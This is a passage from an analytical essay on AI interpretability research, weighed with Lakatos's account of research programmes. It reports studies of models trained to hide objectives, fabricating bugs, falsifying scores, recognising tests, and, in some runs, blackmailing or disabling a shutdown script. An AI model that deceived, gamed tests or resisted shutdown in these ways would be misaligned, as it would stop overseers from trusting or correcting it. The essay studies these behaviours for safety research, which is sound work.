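*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) offers some support from images. Autoencoders trained without pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, seemed able to detect tench afterwards. But the researchers knew which fish was missing and used pictures of it to choose the relevant units. The concept was new only to the autoencoder, whereas Peng and colleagues meant concepts that the researcher cannot name in advance. A more direct test would hide several patterns in a collection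 of texts and compare how many one team finds with an autoencoder and another finds with a language model that reads samples and proposes hypotheses.

Marks defends interpretability on different grounds, and attributes only about 35 per cent of its expected value to finding unknown problems. He sees more value in removing a known problem when no clean data exist to train it away. In his example, a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. A person can read the features it uses and switch off those related to gender, without any examples that break the correlation between gender and profession. He concedes that simply deleting gendered words also worked well in that case.

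### The last two questions

The first three of the five questions were about the prediction that sparse dictionaries would find readable features. The answers to the other two are again an interpretation, not the researchers' own conclusions.

4. *What did they then change?* Most of the changes were to the outer belt: how autoencoders enforce sparsity, what they rebuild and how people label the features. Parameter decomposition goes further and changes the inner belt, by making mechanisms the basic units. The discovery defence leaves the method alone and narrows the claim about what it is for.
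5. *Did the change predict something new, and has anyone confirmed it?* The variants from Gated to Matryoshka mainly improved known weaknesses, and as a series they look degenerating. The prediction that parameter decomposition would avoid splitting was new and has succeeded, in a small model and in the hands of its inventors. The atomic theory's predictions about stable features have also held up, so far in two embedding models. Neither success revives the expectation that failed at DeepMind, that a few readable features would detect harmful requests more reliably than a plain linear probe.

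## Predicting and diagnosing misbehaviour from a model's internals

Anyone can recognise a harmful request by reading it, so a detector for such requests hardly needs to look inside the model. Looking inside would matter more if it revealed a problem that the model's behaviour had not yet shown. Research on this uses internal methods for three purposes, and some are much easier to achieve than others:

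- Explaining means looking inside a model that has already misbehaved to work out why. Researchers know what they have to explain, which leaves them a lot of freedom.
- Finding means searching a model for a fault that someone else has planted. The organisers know the right answer, as LIGO's did with their secret injections, so they can mark the searchers' work.
- Forecasting means predicting from a model's internals a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has planted or observed, and then seeing it happen. This would be interpretability's Neptune.

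### A blind audit

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised the best-known search for a planted fault, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, another program, called a reward model, often scores a language model's responses. Marks's group trained a language model on the idea that reward models have particular biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The language model learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

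Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its internals and search its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

The three successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing itself. Since all three had access to both the model's internals and its training data, the result does not show how much the internals contributed. The training data included documents about the biases, which were a strong clue. Only one team had neither kind of access, so its failure may also have been due to bad luck.

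### Fifty-six planted faults

A larger test shows the differences between the tools more clearly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

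The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
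| Putting the first words of an answer in the model's mouth, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Internal tools helped somewhat on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On models trained more strongly not to confess, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent perform worse.

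But the comparison wasn't quite even. The three text tricks beat plain chat only with a helper model, so the improvement came from trying many varied prompts. The tools that read activations, including the autoencoder, used 50 fixed, general prompts and might have done better with the same variety.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent did not use well, because it used the tools too little, could not tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The tools might therefore rank differently with a more capable investigator. Still, the benchmark does not support the idea that auditors need a model's internals to find what its developers have hidden.

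### Bad advice and the toxic persona

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, showed that training on several other kinds of bad advice also produces it. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

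To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving the text coherent.
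3. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that later training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

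The researchers selected the ten features from a thousand for their ability to cause misalignment, so that ability is weak evidence for this account. The finding that subtracting the features made misaligned models behave better is stronger evidence. The features also had different effects, as strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

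Later work further supports the account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases, and weakening them returned misaligned models almost to normal.

If the characters are there before the bad training, researchers should also be able to find them in a model that hasn't had that training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by extracting the directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions. This is a riskier test than extracting the directions from a model that already misbehaves.

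Harmful training may instead damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to portray other characters as before. If the assistant still turned harmful, the damage would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

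### Did the feature give early warning?

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health-advice examples were bad, but for code they appeared only when three quarters were. The toxic persona's activity had already risen substantially when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

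This is the closest the persona results come to a forecast, but each proportion of bad data was a separate training run, and the models with 5 per cent did not go on to misbehave. The experiment therefore shows that the feature responds to a smaller proportion of bad data than the behavioural test does. The feature's rise at 5 per cent could equally be called a false alarm. The behavioural test was also fairly small and strict, and asking more questions might have turned up a few bad answers at a lower proportion.

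A second result is more promising. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored zero on the same behavioural test. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So a feature chosen for one kind of misbehaviour was also more active in a model with another kind, though the researchers knew they had trained this model to cheat.

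The feature also separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones. But the researchers had ranked features by how much they rose in nine misaligned models, so its success on similar models was partly a result of how it was selected. They describe this as a fairly easy audit because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will and had changed the model only briefly.

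The researchers did find one problem that nobody had planted. A version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not mentioned it. They learned this from the model's answers, not from its features.

### Reading words from the J-space

Researchers found persona features while looking for the cause of one behaviour. A more general result came in July 2026, when a team at Anthropic led by Wes Gurnee reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of a model's activations, which they call the J-space, carries the unspoken steps of its reasoning.

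They find it with a tool called the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. Like gradient maps, the J-lens relies on derivatives, but it averages them over a thousand texts. It therefore reflects what an activation usually leads to, not just its effect in one sentence:

*J* = average of ∂(activations in the last layer) ÷ ∂(activations in this layer)

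word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is the list of activations to read, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for words. The norm step rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out *J* gives the logit lens, an older tool that treats every layer as if it were the last.

The J-lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction. The J-space contains every sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

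Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The J-lens readout from the middle layers includes the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6.

### Which interventions confirmed it

The lens finds directions that affect what a model says, so nobody should be impressed that changing them changes its words. It is not built in that the same directions carry steps the model never puts into words. Gurnee's team tested this in several ways:

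| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of cases (54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Find the step by another method, then swap only the part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Swap only the part outside the J-space | 28%, or 6% with the J-space held fixed |
| Make the same swap in different kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its language | 76 of 192 answers changed to match, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
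| Delete the ten strongest directions at each point | Two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice tests hardly suffered |

The second and third results are the most convincing. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the separately found directions but produced most of the effect.

A direction for "France" might also have changed the answer because it resembles the one for "Paris". If so, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer should work at the same depth in the network, but swapping the step took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda accepted this as good evidence against the simpler explanation. But when his group repeated the test on an open Qwen model, the two swaps worked about equally well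 for some questions.

Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The team gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

### What the workspace theory predicted

The team took the word "workspace" from a neuroscience theory that people become aware of information when a shared channel makes it available to many parts of the brain. The team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. The relevant question for appraising interpretability is whether the comparison predicted anything new.

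The theory predicts that when the brain receives ambiguous input, one interpretation wins suddenly on entering the workspace. The team looked for the same effect in the model by blending the input for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activations changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network they switched sharply from one country to the other. This test did not use the J-lens, yet the switch appeared at the depth where the lens readouts start to make sense. Other researchers had already reported sharp boundaries in middle layers, so the result was only partly unexpected.

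A bolder prediction was that changing what a model would say if interrupted should also change how it acts when it isn't. The team took unfinished work by Claude Haiku 4.5, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model only on a thoughtful answer. They then tested it without such questions.

In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. When the team deleted the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. In a second test, the model had secret instructions to deceive users, and training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. The deletion reversed only part of this improvement and also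 worsened the untrained model's score.

Nanda liked the experiment but thought it hardly supported the theory, because several other theories could have suggested the same training. That objection is fair for the gain in honesty, which anyone might expect after training a model on reflections about honesty. The effect of deleting the words is harder for other theories to explain, at least in the first test. The result confirmed a prediction about training rather than a forecast of misbehaviour.

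### Looking for misbehaviour

The team next tried the J-lens on models with planted faults. In the model from Marks's audit, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of answers, even to questions such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the model with the objective. The J-lens succeeded in finding the planted objective, though the team knew which words to look for.

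Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then to misbehave more widely. On ordinary coding requests, its readouts contained words such as "fake" and "secretly". These words were already present after the model was trained on documents about cheating, but before it had practised any coding tasks. They may have been an early sign of the misbehaviour, or the lens may only have picked up the subject of the documents. Training a model on documents about cheating without making it cheat would help distinguish between these explanations.

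The most interesting cases involve misbehaviour that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it for bad behaviour. In one session, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before its text contained any word about deception. In another session, the model falsified a performance score while the lens showed "manipulation". The researchers could already see the misbehaviour when they examined both sessions, so the lens readings explain it after the fact. They could count as warnings only if the same words were rare in honest sessions.

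The team also studied a staged scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and in 71 per cent of runs the model wrote that the scenario was a test. After the team deleted the directions for such words, the model wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

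The deletion exposed a tendency that the unedited model had not shown, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests that the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda thinks the experiment is confounded, because deleting these directions also stops the model from writing that it is being tested, and what it has written affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect. Nobody has shown that an unedited Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in a situation it took to be real.

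Another Anthropic method, which translates activations into English sentences, suggests that Claude often recognises tests without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports signs of this on 26 per cent of problems in a standard coding test and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. This matters for anyone who relies on behavioural tests, but confirming it would require showing that the model behaves differently when the signs are absent.

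One reader of Nanda's review tested whether the J-lens could detect when an open Qwen model had silently followed a hint, and fixed the success criterion in advance. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier that counts words scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the criterion required. This was one small test on one model, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a simple baseline does nearly as well as an internal method.

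### Objections to the J-space

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the J-space is little more than a measure of what a model is disposed to say. On this view, it is unsurprising that its contents can be reported and reused. He points out that the team excluded the last few layers, where the lens mostly shows the next word, and called this boundary "somewhat post-hoc". He also cites an early analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into three groups of layers shown for Sonnet 4.5.

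Hoel's argument is strongest against the comparison with consciousness. It is weaker against the claim about reasoning, because a disposition to say "spider" need not have controlled the number of legs in the answer. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an invited commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) are more sympathetic and mention several close similarities to the human workspace. They add that Anthropic's report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Some of the evidence may therefore come from tests that outsiders asked for, which makes it harder for Anthropic to choose only favourable ones.

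*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports another attempt to use the method, in which the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is small and old, and the attempt used at most 150 texts to build the lens instead of a thousand. Gurnee's team had said they did not know whether small models have a J-space.

A more serious problem is that researchers can explain away the theory's failures. If a model misbehaves and the J-lens shows nothing, the behaviour may have been automatic, or the relevant concept may have no single-word name. Gurnee's team raise both possibilities and admit they cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space. They already needed such an explanation when swaps of number words mostly failed. Nanda thinks the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact analysis.

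### The five questions

The placements and answers below are an interpretation of the results.

| | Hidden-objective audits | Persona features | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did researchers predict, and when? | That auditors could find a planted goal, before the blind trial | That bad training strengthens existing characters, published with the results | That words a model is ready to say also carry its silent reasoning, published with the results |
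| Did others expect otherwise? | Partly, since questioning the model might do as well | Partly, since the characters might instead break down | Partly, though Hoel thinks much of it follows from the method |
| What did they find? | Three of four teams succeeded, but text-based tools won the larger test | Features that raise and lower misbehaviour | Swaps that change unspoken steps |
| What did they then change? | The test, from human teams to an agent with one tool at a time | The method, by extracting the directions before the bad training | Little so far, though extensions to longer phrases have begun |
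| Did the change predict something new, and has anyone confirmed it? | No, the benefit of internal tools shrank | Yes, that the directions exist beforehand, with early support | Not yet tested |
| Achievement | Finding | Explaining, with a possible early warning | Explaining, and finding with known search words |

None of these results is a prediction of future misbehaviour. The J-space has the best record of new predictions, but those are about reasoning and training.

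### How to test a forecast

Researchers could turn the OpenAI experiment into a forecast with a few changes. They would start training many models, some on data with a little bad advice and others on harmless data full of villains and sarcasm. Early on, while every model still passed the behavioural tests, they would measure the toxic persona in each one. They would record their predictions of which models would later misbehave and roughly when, then finish the training to check them.

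A second team would make predictions from the models' answers alone, using the same amount of computing. If the first team did clearly better and raised few false alarms on the harmless data, the internal feature would have provided information that the second team did not get from the answers. Because the bad advice in this test is planted, the last step would be to repeat the test on an ordinary training run, where nobody knows in advance whether anything will go wrong.

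## The laboratories' turn to practical aims in 2025 and 2026

For years, the most ambitious interpretability researchers wanted a complete explanation of how a network works, circuit by circuit. Two of the largest teams no longer treat this as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change on 1 December 2025, and Anthropic's on 3 December 2026. Both now choose problems mainly for their relevance to AI safety.

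### Google DeepMind's change of aim

DeepMind's old aim was to work out a network's whole procedure from its weights. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that their own and others' progress towards this had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with large errors, and nothing suggested that these would go away. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, so the experiment did not clearly show what the disabled part had done. A modern assistant may also write pages of reasoning and use several tools before it answers, which leaves far more to explain than a single prediction.

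The team now starts from a goal for future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. Since nobody can study future models yet, the team picks a measurable problem in a current model as a stand-in, which it calls a proxy task. It tries the simplest methods first and develops a new one only if those fail.

Its main example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition, and subtracted it from the activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The method worked even though Lindsey's group understood little of what was going on inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better.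 However, if the direction also contained something about misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks it important to check.

In another example, the team did not need internal methods. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they said in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

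DeepMind gave up on complete reverse engineering and cut back its work on autoencoders. In hindsight, the team thought it had spent too much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores without knowing what score would be good enough. It learned more from the failure to detect harmful requests. The team still uses probes and steering, and it still uses autoencoders to find things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but usually for only about two weeks before they have to look for a task that tests what they have found.

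### Anthropic's change a year later

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says his team used to have much the same aim as DeepMind's: to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it no longer studies models only at the level of small components.

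Lindsey argues for the change mainly from the current needs of safety work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. He also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

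Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain its behaviour in 2025. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, internal methods could overtake this simple method without having improved. Lindsey's worry suggests that internal methods should have the largest advantage on the models that write down the least, a prediction that someone could record in advance.

### Was the ambitious aim a mistake?

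In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had argued, partly on the field's record, that full reverse engineering was the wrong goal. Besides saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, they cite a neuron in BERT whose strongest responses seemed to share a pattern, which vanished when researchers tried a different collection of texts. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Finding the components that handled one task took months, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns on a decade of work to be "roughly nonexistent".

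The list of failures is accurate, but it leaves out successes such as the board representation in Othello-GPT. Most of the failures are also failures of methods, which belong to the outer belt. A long run of failed methods is some evidence against the aim they served, especially when the successes come from small models, but it cannot show that the next method will fail.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument, which would apply to any method, is about the complexity of models. They doubt that anyone will explain a model by following every neuron, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which include many of the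 dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, or a very long explanation that people consult in pieces. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and DeepMind's team largely agrees with it. They think that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of the networks' behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. They also think that almost all the successes have come from the legible part.

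Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons without first explaining the parts. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is not neutral, but the direction that Lindsey's group subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is a tool of this kind. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and linked to his earlier criticisms. He deserves some credit for years of public scepticism, but his prediction that the work would disappoint was vague, and research often disappoints.

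In August 2025, Potts answered sceptics of interpretability. He thinks it is wiser to judge claims one by one than to dismiss a whole area, and recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He expects networks to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and he notes that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also lists cases in which interpretability led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers.

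Potts concedes a lot on safety, writing that he still had no success story. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the instructions they gave it. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or got a warning from the model's internals.

Judging claim by claim is sensible for existing results, but it helps less when a laboratory is deciding whether to fund another five years of work, because the claims from that work do not exist yet. The laboratory needs to judge the whole series of claims, which is why Lakatos judged programmes. Potts also reminds discouraged colleagues that number theory looked useless before modern encryption. But he lists only fields that turned out well, and Blondlot could have made the same argument in 1904 for his work on N-rays, which turned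 out not to exist.

Leo Gao, a researcher who has worked on sparse circuits at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim soon after DeepMind's announcement. He sees it as a long-term bet on finding circuits that are sufficient for a behaviour (they produce it on their own) and necessary for it (it disappears without them). He expects this deeper understanding to carry over to new models better than shallow tools. His argument would be stronger with a test, such as taking a circuit and a steering direction from one model and seeing which better predicts its successor's behaviour. The necessary-and-sufficient standard also needs care, because in Méloux's experiments on small networks, dozens of circuits could each reproduce the same behaviour.

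Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to how DeepMind's team chooses problems. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and thinks planning for results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue with it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. Its members disagree about how much of it to do.

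Nanda seems to have lost more hope than the joint statement suggests. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead". Cammarata, by contrast, thinks the prospects are much better than he had feared. If he is right about neurons, sparse autoencoders were a detour that caused part of DeepMind's disappointment.

### Amodei's forecast of an MRI for AI

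In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He meant a check-up with a high chance of finding many kinds of problem in even a very advanced model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He also wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

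The deadline for the longer forecast falls between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge it. The best recent evidence in its favour is Anthropic's method for translating activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it. Agents with the tool could succeed even without the model's training data, which all the successful teams in Marks's audit had been able to search.

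The translation may contain mistakes, though, because training rewards descriptions that allow the activation to be reconstructed accurately and does not directly reward truth. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the translator can invent the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples by independent methods, which reduces the first worry for those examples but does not help an auditor who has only the translation.

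The 2027 goal looks much less secure. The audits so far used faults that organisers had planted, and in the largest audit, text-based tools found more faults than tools that examine a model's internals. Detection of "most model problems" is also hard to verify, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. In a fair test, outsiders would plant a large and varied set of faults, set the pass mark in advance and include models without planted faults to measure false alarms.

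Even if the forecast comes true, it will not vindicate full reverse engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. A scan of an AI might likewise be useful with only a very partial understanding of the system.

### Beating a baseline and predicting a fact

DeepMind and Anthropic now ask above all whether a tool helps. This is an engineer's standard, and it differs from Lakatos's. A tool can win a comparison without anyone learning a new fact about networks, and a discovery can be of no practical use. Some of the cases separate the two standards fairly clearly:

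| Case | Did an internal method beat simpler ones? | Did researchers confirm a new prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT | Nobody needed it to | Yes |
| Autoencoder probes for harmful requests | No | No, the prediction failed |
| Subtracting test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 | Probably, since realistic tests are hard to write | Not clearly |
| Gemini and the shutdown script | No, reading its reasoning was enough | Yes, that a clearer prompt would stop it |

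*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that in practice the engineer's standard displaces the other one. Internal methods require substantial resources, and evaluators compare them with text-based methods that do not. Only the work that wins this comparison then survives, whether or not it explains anything.

DeepMind's team asks for baselines when the contribution is a method. When the contribution is an explanation, the task used to test it can be a non-trivial prediction of what some intervention will do. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Lakatos could have accepted this rule almost unchanged. But the team also lets researchers choose the task after the insight. A task chosen late can still be a real test, although someone with many tasks to choose from will probably find one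 that supports the insight.

Sometimes an engineer needs the explanation as well. Potts compares researchers who think AI can do without theory to structural engineers who think they can do without models of wind. A recent example is "unlearning", or training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Several unlearning methods work if the test is whether the model answers fewer questions correctly. But Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, someone may be able to recover it, which a buyer who looked only at the test scores would not expect.

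The Information reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire. The talks are good evidence that a leading laboratory wants what Goodfire does, but they do little to show that Cammarata is right about superposition, because a company can want a team for its tools and skills, or to keep it from a competitor. Google's funding of cold fusion research likewise did not show that cold fusion works.

### What the teams gave up

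DeepMind and Anthropic both gave up an aim rather than a hard core, which in Lakatos's sense consists of claims. DeepMind's team still believes that networks contain structure that people can find and state, and it has not denied that features and circuits are real. But it has lost confidence that people can explain everything important in a network, which is the strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its doubts about the messy rules cast some doubt on the weak form too.

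Whether the change was sensible depends on the problem the researchers were trying to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about René Descartes, who thought that whirlpools in a fluid carried the planets round the Sun. His theory was a fairly reasonable attempt to explain the planets' motion. It looks much more reasonable given that he also had to avoid contradicting the Church's teaching that the Earth stands still, since in his theory the Earth does not move relative to the fluid around it.

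DeepMind's team says its goal is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turns out well. It wants results within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. Given that goal, leaving a slow line of research for a faster one is reasonable even if the slow one would eventually succeed. For someone whose goal is to understand how networks work, the same decision is a loss. The team itself says that it is giving up in a strictly technical sense.

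The turn to practical aims makes some failures easier to notice. A probe that does worse than a simpler one has clearly failed, whereas a slightly better reconstruction score could keep a project going for years. But the turn also makes it harder to notice if interpretability as a whole is failing. DeepMind's team will use any method that works, including reading a model's written reasoning, and it describes the Sonnet 4.5 steering as a use of internals that is not interpretability. If the team succeeds, interpretability may have contributed little, and outsiders could easily miss this. One remedy would be to publish, for every project, how far simple methods got before anyone looked inside the model.

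### Feyerabend's objection

Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criterion has no time limit, so a scientist who is losing can always ask for more time. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, quotes Feyerabend's question: "why not wait a bit longer?" Without a time limit, the criterion provides no guidance. Setting a deadline does not solve the problem, because if a theory deserves patience after one failed prediction, a programme may deserve patience the day after its deadline. Any particular date looks arbitrary, and imposing one repeats the haste that Lakatos had criticised in Popper.

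Lakatos's reply relied on the honest public record he asked for. He thought people may play a risky game as long as they do not deceive themselves about the risk. He also wanted the record to have consequences. Editors could reject papers that only restate the programme's position or explain away its failures, and foundations could refuse funding.

This doesn't fully answer Feyerabend, because an editor or a foundation also has to decide when to act, and the criterion doesn't specify a date either. But it does separate two questions that are easy to confuse. Supporters and critics could agree on how a programme has done so far, because that is a matter of record. Whether to continue also depends on the cost, the alternatives and how soon somebody needs an answer.

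By this standard DeepMind's team behaved well. It published its failed prediction about autoencoders, explained what it had measured badly and named the obstacles that made it change course. Even Hendrycks thanked Nanda, saying that most people change direction quietly. The team's two-week limit on exploration is arbitrary in just the way Feyerabend described, and the team knows this, since it lets people deliberately extend the limit. Such a limit is good enough for a small project, because stopping too early does little harm and someone else can take up the idea again. But stopping a whole programme can scatter people and skills that take years to replace.

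### Is the ambitious programme merely stagnant?

Branahl proposes a third verdict, "stagnant", besides progressive and degenerating. A programme is stagnant if it has stopped producing empirical results because of obstacles outside its researchers' control. The verdict is neutral because nobody can tell without results whether the programme is promising. His main examples come from fundamental physics, where theorists can have plenty of ideas but no way to test them experimentally.

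The ambitious aim mostly does not belong in this category. Branahl explicitly excludes fields that have plenty of unexplained data but no adequate theory, because there the theory has to be changed or abandoned. Ambitious interpretability looks much more like those fields, since researchers with access to a model can read every weight, rerun the model as often as they like and change any part of it.

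Defenders of the ambitious programme could name two outside obstacles to its progress. Researchers outside the large companies usually cannot examine the strongest models, and until recently nobody had the staff to study millions of neurons one at a time. The second obstacle is now shrinking, and Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale people could not manage. If a shortage of labour held the programme back, it should now speed up noticeably, and if it does not, its defenders can no longer blame that shortage.

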